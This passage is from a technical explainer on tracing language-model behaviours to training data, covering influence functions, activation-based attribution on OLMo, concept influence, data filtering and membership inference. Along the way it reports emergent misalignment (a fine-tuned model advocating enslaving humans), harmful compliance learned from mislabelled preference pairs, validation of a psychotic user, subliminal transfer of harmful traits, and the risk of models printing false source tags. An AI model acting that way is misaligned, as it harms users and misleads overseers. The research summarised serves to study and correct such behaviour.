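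After a one-time calculation for the scaling, the method needs no gradients for individual passages. But it must process the whole corpus twice for each output, which the researchers themselves call impractical for industrial models. It also keeps only one curvature value for each weight. And because step 4 discards the sign, a passage that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

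Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small GPT-2-style models. They took one training step on the passages that each method ranked highest and measured the percentage change in the probability of the output. For a model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, the top ten passages changed the probability by 77.7 percent for their method, 57.0 percent for BM25 (the word-matching formula) and 8.9 percent for TrackStar, compared with 8.8 percent for random passages. BM25 did better for the single top passage, with a change of 159.1 percent against 133.8 percent for their method. They also tested whose style a model had picked up from a small collection of literary texts. There, their method's top 20 passages changed the probability by 471 percent, and BM25's by 104 percent.

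This measure favors their method. Passages score highly if they strongly affect the output in one training step, and the method picks passages that training on the output strongly affects. Because the formula is symmetric, these should be largely the same passages. Retraining is a fairer test. For four outputs from the literary model, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained from scratch. The loss on the output rose most when they removed the passages their own method had chosen. This is counterfactual evidence, but it is limited to four outputs from a model trained on 2 million tokens.

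### A test with retrained models

Earlier results had given reasons to doubt influence scores on large models. Grosse and colleagues found that the scores depended heavily on surface features of the text. In a study mainly about how models learn procedures for reasoning, Ruis and colleagues found a document supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues reported that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact. These results don't settle whether the scores were wrong, because a passage that states a fact may not be the one that taught it to the model.

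Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked by retraining what their models had learned from which sentences:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the sentences with that property from the training data.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data.
3. They gave both models pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept the pairs for which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model did not.
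4. They subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the correct one, and ranked the sentences by the difference.
5. They counted how many of the top ten sentences had the property.

They trained models of up to 356 million parameters on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To save computation, they scored a sample of 5 million sentences. The table shows the results for grammar at 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The last four columns give the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property.

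| Correct example | Accuracy, full → filtered | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 98.1 → 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7 → 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | Level with K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore") | 86.0 → 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
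| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 75.0 → 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on every construction. The paper describes gradient similarity as consistently the weakest, but gradient similarity clearly beat TrackStar on the questions.

BM25's perfect score is weak evidence about which sentences the model learned from. The two versions of a reflexive sentence differ in one word, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues had also identified the reflexive sentences by searching for such words, so BM25 found exactly the sentences their filter had marked.

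Facts were harder to trace. The researchers started with 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and kept those whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. For the model trained on a general corpus, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names. For one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, at most 26 percent did. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind, and both beat BM25 in the contrast test. BM25's contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" depends almost entirely on the word "France", so it could hardly tell a sentence about Paris and France from one about France alone.

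The test itself may partly explain the low scores. Filtering should make a model lose facts, and the Wikipedia model lost 261, but it also gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. The other model lost 52 and gained 30. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the gains came from removing competing answers. For instance, removing "Warsaw" can let the model answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. If many of the losses were similar side effects, or just differences between two training runs, then some of the 261 facts did not depend on the removed sentences about them, and no method could have traced them to those sentences. Each model was trained with only one random seed, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The grammar results are less affected by this problem. For reflexives at 5.6 billion tokens, the filtered model lost 354 pairs and gained 103.

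Many of the sentences counted as grammar misses contained part of the construction. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it teaches the model to match a masculine noun with a masculine pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Frequent mentions of Paris could well make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital, so some of these sentences may have been real causes. Others look like errors of the method. Twenty-two percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length to stop a few very large ones from dominating, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

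An investigator who starts from one odd output, such as "Gravity is memory seen from outside", has no wrong version to subtract. For the reflexives and the "anymore" sentences, the rankings were much worse without this subtraction, so it may help to write a contrasting sentence, like "Gravity is pressure seen from outside", and look for documents that support "memory" over "pressure". Otherwise the ranking may consist of texts that support the sentence's general structure.

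These results come from small models of a single design, and the filters were imperfect. In a check of 100 sentences, only 62 percent of those removed for the "Which girls ran?" construction contained it. The researchers estimate that repeating all the experiments would take about 730 hours on one graphics processor. Doing the same with a frontier model would be infeasible.

### How far the methods agree

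If several methods estimate the same thing well, they should produce similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

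Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and those from gradient and embedding methods were almost uncorrelated. This pattern held across base models and tasks, so it probably did not result from one particular choice of data. Rankings often correlated weakly even within the gradient family, and the two embedding models agreed most closely.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method will rank higher, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently scored above 0.75. Across families, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only between word matching and embeddings. They think the high accuracy within the gradient family suggests that its methods agree on the relative importance of documents, even when their overall rankings correlate weakly.

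That reading is too generous because the test fits a separate rule for each output, and the rule can be "reverse the order". Two methods with opposite rankings would score a perfect 1. When the accuracy is high and the average correlation is near zero, the most likely explanation is that the methods rank documents in a similar order for some outputs and in reverse for others. A document at the top of one method's list could then be at the bottom of the other's, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to find what caused an output.

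Some of the disagreement is unimportant, because most of 1,000 random documents have almost no influence on a given output and the order in which two methods rank them hardly matters. But a measure that gives more weight to the top-ranked documents showed the same divide between families.

In individual documents, BM25 often matched instructions and persona descriptions that recurred throughout the data. The other families tended to group examples by what the answer does, placing refusals next to statements about a knowledge cutoff date even though their topics were unrelated. Grouping by what the answer does seems more useful for explaining a chatbot's habit of refusing, while BM25's kind of matching may be more useful for tracing a copied sentence.

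Influence scores also depend on implementation. Sindlinger and colleagues compared ways of applying the same curvature estimate. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave nearly identical rankings, with a correlation of at least 0.97. The results of scoring outputs in batches, as Grosse and colleagues had done, correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the versions that shorten the gradients. The check covered only 16 sentence pairs per construction, but it is a reason to report exactly how a score was computed.

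### Objections to leave-one-out

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum where the Hessian has an inverse, which is normally not true of language models. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature. In the three-number example, a λ of 0.5 changes the prediction for removing the 9 from 2.33 to 2.89, further from the true 1.5. Deng and colleagues explain that damping in effect penalizes moving away from the current weights. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence functions in neural networks approximate a different quantity from leave-one-out. Roughly, the functions estimate how the model would respond to losing an example if its weights and its other predictions had to stay close to their current values.

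Defenders can reply that this is still a sensible question about a trained model, but it differs from asking what would have happened if the developer had never used the document. A report should state which question a score addresses. Unrolling methods come closer to answering the second question.

Influence functions can also underestimate the importance of text that the model predicts well. Once a model predicts a passage with near certainty, the loss and gradient are close to zero, so many methods score the passage as unimportant. The model might have learned the gravity sentence from the forum post early in training, yet the post could have almost no gradient by the end. Scaling all gradients to the same length counteracts this but introduces the fragments that Sindlinger and colleagues found.

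Randomness in training is a deeper difficulty, because two runs on identical data give slightly different models if the order of the examples or the starting weights differ. Suppose the log-probability of the gravity sentence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing the post lowers it by 0.001 on average. An investigator would need about 80,000 runs with the post and 80,000 without it to detect that difference at two standard errors. With this much variation, the effect of the post on a particular model has little meaning. An investigator can instead estimate how removing the post would shift the whole distribution of possible models, or hold the random choices fixed and ask only about the run that took place, as MAGIC does. The second approach suits an investigation of one particular chatbot, but its answer may not hold for the next training run.

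Redundant examples are a reason to estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect. Suppose a model will write the gravity sentence if it has seen at least one of two identical posts. Removing only one post changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an example's effect over all the orders in which a developer could have added the examples. Each post comes before the other in half of the orders and makes the difference when it does, so each scores ½. This seems a fairer way to divide credit between two authors, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what deleting one post would do, since that would change nothing. Shapley values are also even harder to compute than leave-one-out because they depend on the effects of training on many different subsets.

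The most practical objection is that deleting high-scoring examples often does not have the predicted effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied when models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In one example that it rated helpful, a user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that it could not give one for a fictional character. They then deleted the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5 percent of the examples, or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

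The results were weak, inconsistent, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights produced no steady pattern either. Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. The effect was substantially larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples.

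Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores find examples that can affect the behaviour, even if reweighting fails to show it. This is more useful for changing a model than for explaining one. Influence scores probably favour questions similar to those the researchers tested, and such questions are well suited to teaching a model to decline, regardless of what their original responses had taught it. If the original responses had caused the behaviour, deleting them should have weakened it, unless other examples taught the same thing. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to delete the whole group of similar examples and retrain.

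## Tracing a behaviour to groups of training data

Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from flattering people and looks for the training data responsible. The chatbot may praise a poem, a business plan or a theory of gravity, and two flattering replies need not share a distinctive word. An influence function, which estimates how removing a training example would change an output, usually takes one text as its query. If that text praises a poem, the top-ranked examples may be about poems rather than flattery. The developer therefore needs a query that captures what flattering replies have in common.

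Looking for groups of examples also helps, because a habit may come from thousands of examples that each have a tiny effect. An investigator can group examples by source, such as everything one model wrote, or by topic, by clustering their embeddings. Grouping by topic is a poor way to isolate flattery, since a dataset can contain both flattering and blunt replies to the same poem. Grouping examples by the patterns they produce in a model's activations may separate the flattering replies from the blunt ones.

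### Turning a behaviour into a direction

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) built such a query from activations. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after direct preference optimisation on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

1. Find a prompt p that the two checkpoints answer differently. Call the earlier checkpoint's reply r₀ and the later one's r₁.
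2. Run both replies through the earlier checkpoint, average the activations ā at one layer over each reply's tokens, and subtract: v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).
3. Do the same for the accepted answer r⁺ and the rejected answer r⁻ in every preference pair d: v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻).
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine between v_d and v_behaviour.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and preference training changed the reply "I am software" to "I am awake", giving a behaviour vector of (4, 3). A pair with an excited answer chosen over a sober one might have the vector (4, 0) and a score of 0.8. A pair with a denial of consciousness chosen over a claim of it might have the vector (−4, −3) and a score of −1. A pair with an answer chosen for its bold headings might have the vector (−3, 4) and a score of 0.

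The ranking relies on the assumptions that a behaviour corresponds roughly to a direction in the activations and that training on a pair pushes the model from the rejected answer towards the accepted one. The cosine also does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so a pair whose answers barely differ can score as high as one whose answers differ greatly.

### The retraining test on OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri traced a weakness in the model's refusals. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B still refused harmful requests made on their own, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The earlier checkpoint almost never complied with such prompts. On 120 of them, with 100 replies to each, 7.6 percent of the later checkpoint's replies were harmful.

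To build the query, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept 150 that drew a harmful reply only from the later checkpoint and only with the formatting instruction, then averaged the behaviour vectors for these requests. Adding twice this average to the earlier checkpoint's activations showed that its direction influences the behaviour. The rate of harmful replies rose from 0 to 29 percent on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one.

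They then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs. In the top pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused it. Nobody had planted these pairs. OLMo's developers had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and in these cases GPT-4o had apparently graded the compliant answer above the refusal.

For the causal test, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected labels, then repeated the preference training. They compared their ranking with one based on gradients and one based on a language model's ratings of how toxic each answer was. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after retraining.

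| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Language model as judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Activation differences | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activation differences, about 8 percent of the data, reduced harmful replies by 63 percent. Switching the labels on those pairs instead gave a 78 percent reduction. Removing random pairs had little effect, so the chosen pairs contributed to the behaviour.

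It is less clear that activation differences are the best way to rank the pairs. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, gradients and the judge both did better, so they may be more useful for producing a short list of pairs to investigate. The runs with random removal ended between 6.7 and 8.2 percent, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the result by a percentage point or so. The gap between 2.9 and 3.6 percent with 30,000 pairs removed could therefore be due to chance. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

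Switching random labels also lowered the rate, to 5.0 percent. This probably weakened preference training in general, since scores on a maths test fell from 72.5 percent to between 68 and 70 percent whichever ranking the researchers used. That weakening may also explain part of the 78 percent reduction.

Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with activation differences, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers generated 100 replies to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. A language model had to rate all 3.2 million replies, while the judge had to rate only about 757,000 answers to rank the whole dataset. For a single behaviour, the judge may well be cheaper overall. Activation differences save more when an investigator reuses the preference pairs'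 vectors for many behaviours.

Another way to group the data is by which of the 20 models wrote each answer. Xiao and Aranguri measured the share of each model's accepted answers that were in the top 3,000 pairs. It was 1.9 percent for InternLM 2.5 20B and 0.8 percent for the whole dataset. Removing every pair with an answer from the four most over-represented models reduced the rate of harmful replies to 2.3 percent. Scoring each pair by its best match with any of the 150 separate vectors gave a slightly different four, and removing their pairs reduced the rate to 1.2 percent.

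Each of the two sets of four models wrote about a quarter of all accepted answers, so removing either set cuts a lot of data. The paper reports no result for removing four models at random. The four models selected using the judge's ranking were entirely different and wrote only 8 percent of the accepted answers, but removing them still reduced the rate to 3.0 percent. So either the fault was spread over many models, or removing almost any four would have helped.

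### Looking for changes without a suspect

An investigator can also use these vectors to look for unexpected behaviours. Xiao and Aranguri randomly sampled real user prompts and preference pairs, and computed the cosine for each prompt with each pair. They then grouped the rows of the resulting table with Ward's method, which starts with each row in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups.

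One cluster linked prompts where the later checkpoint used more bold text to training pairs whose accepted answers also used more. Another involved longer replies to greetings, and a third involved compliance with harmful requests. A separate check of the harmless clusters found that the later checkpoint used about six times as many bold markers and that its replies to greetings averaged 34 tokens instead of 20. Similar clusters appeared in other random samples. In OLMo 3 7B, the method found a cluster of harmful role-play prompts, on which preference training had raised the rate of harmful replies from 39 to 70 percent.

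A person still has to read each cluster and decide what it means. The cluster that pointed to the weakness with formatting instructions contained both requests with such instructions and general harmful requests. The paper says that the method revealed this weakness, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the same study from Goodfire, the company where Aranguri works, does not claim that clustering alone would have identified the specific weakness.

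*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* raises a deeper objection. It applied the same ranking to a case close to the awakening example, in which OLMo 3 7B had begun to validate a psychotic user's beliefs after preference training. In the top pair, the preferred response went along with the user, which seems to explain the change. But in the bottom pair, the preferred response was a refusal. The ranking does not show why the model learned from one pair and not the other, and it would have a top pair even if the data had not caused the change.

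They therefore tried a harder test, predicting changes before training. They averaged the vectors of a whole dataset, measured how far this average pointed towards each of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, and compared the resulting ranking of values with the actual changes. The correlations were mostly positive, but much of the success may come from how readily the model refuses. In one failed case, the model became less safe even though the accepted answers were safer than the rejected ones. The accepted answers were still less safe than what the model would have written by itself, which cannot be seen by comparing them only with the rejected answers.

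### Measuring influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, kept the influence function but changed its query. They replaced the loss on one output with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. If v is a direction that represents flattery and a(x) is the model's activation on a text x, the strength of the concept is f_v(x) = v · a(x). By the same reasoning as for an ordinary influence function, removing a training example z changes this strength by about:

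(1/n) ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

As before, H is the curvature of the loss. A negative result means that z strengthened the concept, since removing z weakens it. The method still needs a test text x, but the gradient now depends on how strongly the model represents the text as flattering, rather than on how to reproduce every word.

This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also derived two shortcuts. They dropped the curvature and the details of how weights affect activations, which leaves scores that need no gradients:

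- **Projection difference:** v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the response in the training example and y′ is what the model would have written
- **Vector filter:** v · a(x, y)

If a model already flatters everyone who shows it a poem, training on one more flattering response to a poem teaches it little. The projection difference accounts for this, unlike the vector filter, which is close to the score that Yang and colleagues used to look for sycophancy in training datasets. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with the full method, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

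To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues mixed ordinary examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice, insecure code or incorrect maths. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the mixtures, removed the examples each method ranked highest and trained again. Concept Influence reduced "evil" behaviour more reliably than ordinary influence functions. The shortcuts were competitive when the bad examples resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths, which does not look evil.

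The methods were also tested on a dataset of real conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a large saving in data, but the evil score was only 1.5 points lower than with the full set.

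### Grouping examples with a sparse autoencoder

A ranked list of examples does not show what the examples have in common. To find out, Kowal and colleagues grouped them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called features. For an activation h, the autoencoder computes the strengths s of the features and then tries to rebuild h from them:

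s = max(0, W·h + b), h ≈ D·s + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the rebuilt activation accurate while keeping most strengths at zero, commonly by minimising ‖h − D·s − c‖² + λ Σ sᵢ, where λ sets the penalty for using features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers name a feature by interpreting the texts that activate it most, often with the help of a language model, and the names can be wrong.

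Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the features they activated above a threshold, then added up the influence of each group. Their test query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of the influence in them came from the bad half of the training data. Removing whole groups also changed the model's behaviour more when Concept Influence had chosen them.

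The paper also reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence than with influence functions, but the two scores measure different quantities, so the ratio means little. The groups show how Gemma represents the examples, because the autoencoder belonged to a Gemma model. The fine-tuned model was Qwen 2.5, which may represent them differently.

### Emergent misalignment and its sources

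The bad medical advice and insecure code in these tests come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans. One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to write in the voices of many characters, including villains, and the bad examples then strengthen a villain's features.

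Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for web text that such features might come from.

1. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They trained other copies on good advice in the same field. The first group gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, and the second almost never.
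2. With sparse autoencoders, they computed how much more active each feature was in the harmful copy than in the good one on the same 44 prompts. Because both copies had learned from the same field, differences due to the field alone should cancel out.
3. From the features that had shifted most, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested mockery, manipulation or similar traits. They added each feature's direction to the activations of a good copy. About one in five made it misaligned, and the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. Randomly chosen features from the same list almost never did.
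4. They ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by the average activation of each of 23 features.

Many of the top documents, often from blogs and fan pages, described fictional villains, domination or coercion. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on all kinds of subjects. For some features, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents, so a search by topic would have missed the pattern.

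The documents came from an open corpus because the developers of the four models have not published their training data. Even if the models had trained on these exact pages, a page that strongly activates a feature may not have helped create it. Testing that would require pretraining a model without such pages, which the researchers could not afford.

The researchers did test whether the documents could cause misalignment in a finished model. For three features, they selected 1,000 documents, added a matching prompt to each, and lightly cleaned the text. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced at most 4.6 percent misaligned answers, in a run where 32 percent of answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on those produced up to 10.4 percent misaligned answers in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent. When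 the questions and answers were inspired by random documents instead, Gemma 3 gave 4.0 percent misaligned answers.

The documents' content therefore mattered, but relevant content alone was not enough. The cleaned documents were also paired with prompts, so the pairing does not explain the difference. The form of the text might, since a blog post about a villain does not read like an assistant's answer, while everything GPT-4o-mini wrote presumably did. Human-written answers on the same themes would show whether the models respond to the form of an answer or to something particular to text from a language model.

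### When filtering does not work

If a group of training examples causes a behaviour, removing the group should weaken the behaviour. Rosser and Lee tested this on seven behaviours of OLMo 3 7B and found that removal mostly failed to weaken them. The behaviours included heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of every question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

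Repeating the full fine-tuning many times would have taken too much compute, so they used a smaller version. They took OLMo 3 after mid-training, a late part of pretraining with more maths, code and instructions, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the original set. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They ranked the examples with four methods: a language model judge, a classifier trained on activations, activation differences, and EK-FAC influence functions. Then they removed the top 10 or 25 percent, trained again, and compared the results with those from random removal.

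For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal, with refusal the main exception. About 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not reduce how often the model produced "your feelings are valid". Deleting every bold marker from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, its answers still became more liberal and presented both sides more often.

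The methods themselves can work. As a control, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed half of this mixture according to each ranking.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
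| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Filtering by activation differences removed fewer risky examples than filtering by EK-FAC but reduced misalignment much more. Some risky examples may contribute more to misalignment than others, but if each method had only one training run, the difference could be due to chance.

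Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. The lesson may be spread so thinly over the data that no removable group contains it, or the model may have learned the behaviour before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant character that almost any chat data brings out. They lean towards the second. The mid-training data already included assistant dialogues, and starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," moved it closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours. But the mid-trained model did not start refusing harmful requests, which suggests that fine-tuning taught refusal rather than bringing it out. When they added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems, refusals returned.

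The setup weakens the result somewhat. The small fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3, so a change in a behaviour score may partly reflect how well the model was acting as an assistant. The judge also had odd instructions for finding examples that teach the model to validate feelings. It had to ignore the topic and look for signs such as deference to the user, which could have made it overlook the obvious examples. But the other methods failed too, and the test with bold markers did not depend on any ranking.

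Xiao and Aranguri's success may therefore not carry over to flattery. They traced a change in refusals, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out. In both cases the model had learned the behaviour during the training stage under study, from examples that clearly showed it. An investigator should first check whether the behaviour was present before that stage, because removing examples from a later stage can't remove a behaviour the model learned earlier.

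### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers, and traits could pass through code and written reasoning.

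The effect generally required both models to come from the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that both start with the weights θ₀, and that giving the first model (the teacher) its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from those of the second model (the student) by about JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is:

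Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so to a first approximation the step never moves the student against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the inputs are about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. Both affect its number lists equally, but only the second affects how much it likes owls. Training the teacher to like owls raises the second weight by 2, which also changes its number lists by 2. The student is trained only on the lists, so training raises both of its weights, which makes it like owls more. If the student came from a different base model, the weight that changes its number lists might not affect how much it likes owls.

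This argument covers one small step in which the student copies the teacher's exact outputs. In practice, students usually learn from sampled text, which contains less information. Schrodi and colleagues studied that case in 2025 and found that most of the effect came from a small number of tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped the transfer. The effect also seems fragile, because small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually had the same result.

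A text search would not find the source of such a trait, and neither would a language model reading the examples, because no individual list of numbers refers to owls. A record of which model wrote each example is more useful. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on maths solutions written by an earlier version that often claimed to be conscious. To test whether the new chatbot picked up this habit from the solutions, the developer could have a version without the habit solve the same problems, then retrain the chatbot on those solutions instead.

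Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain why model-written answers worked better than web documents in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and Gemma models were trained on them, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemma are not known to share a base model.

### Training a model to name its sources

Keeping track of sources is easier if the developer plans for it. *DebugLM*, which trains a model to report where its answers came from, gives each dataset its own tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model sees every training example in two forms, once as usual and once with a special debug token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

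L = L_standard + β · L_debug

β controls how much weight the tags get. Ordinary users never see the tags, because the model adds one only when the debug token is present.

The researchers tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, including medical questions, safety examples and questions about invented authors. On new questions, the models identified the right dataset about 96 percent of the time on average. They could also learn finer tags, such as one for each of 199 authors. When an answer needed facts from two sources, both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten samples in more than 99 percent of cases, but this measure does not penalise additional wrong tags.

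In these tests, the correct dataset is the one the test question came from. Nobody removed a dataset to see whether the answer would change, so the accuracy shows that the model can recognise which dataset a question and answer resemble. A separate text classifier with 1 billion parameters scored slightly higher, at about 98 percent, without access to the model's weights. A high score therefore does not show that the model can look up what caused its answer.

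*DebugLM* argues that the tags reflect more than surface style. When the researchers turned questions into multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter, the model still named the dataset, while the external methods did much worse. But the model also had the question as input, while those methods appear to have used only the answer. A fairer comparison would give them the question too.

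The tags also cover only the datasets that the developer tagged, which excludes both models' pretraining data. If a model claimed to be awake because of novels in that data, it could still output only one of its five tags, which would be wrong however confident the model was. Overlapping datasets cause a similar problem, because two of them may teach the same habit while the model outputs the tag for only one.

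The model can also learn to refuse when a developer puts a dataset's tag in front of a question that the dataset covers. This worked almost perfectly in the tests and could help in an emergency. But the refusal only hides the behaviour without removing it from the weights, so it cannot replace retraining without the dataset. *DebugLM* acknowledges that someone who fine-tunes the model later could teach it to print false tags. An investigator who receives a tagged model from someone else would therefore need the training records to check the tags.

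## When the training data is closed or no single source exists

The developers of the leading commercial chatbots keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it or retrain the model with part of the data removed. If the chatbot in the awakening example is one of these, the investigator has to judge from the model's behaviour whether the developer trained it on the forum post about gravity. Even an investigator with all the data may find that no single document was responsible for the sentence.

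### Testing whether a text was in the training set

Membership inference tries to find out from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on, so the basic score measures how well the model predicts the text. A common version is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here L is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if its perplexity is below a set threshold.

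A low perplexity may only mean that the text is easy to predict. "This changes the way we think about the universe" would have a low perplexity under almost any model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compare the score with that of a reference model. Suppose the chatbot has a perplexity of 8 on the stock phrase and 15 on the gravity sentence, while a reference model trained on neither has 9 and 60. The comparison suggests that the gravity sentence is more likely to have been in the chatbot's training data, despite its higher perplexity, because the chatbot's score on it is only a quarter of the reference model's. The reference model should have been trained on similar data, or the difference may only mean that the chatbot was trained on more physics.

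In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well membership inference can work when researchers control the training. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a dataset. For each text, they could compare the target model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on it and those that had not. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

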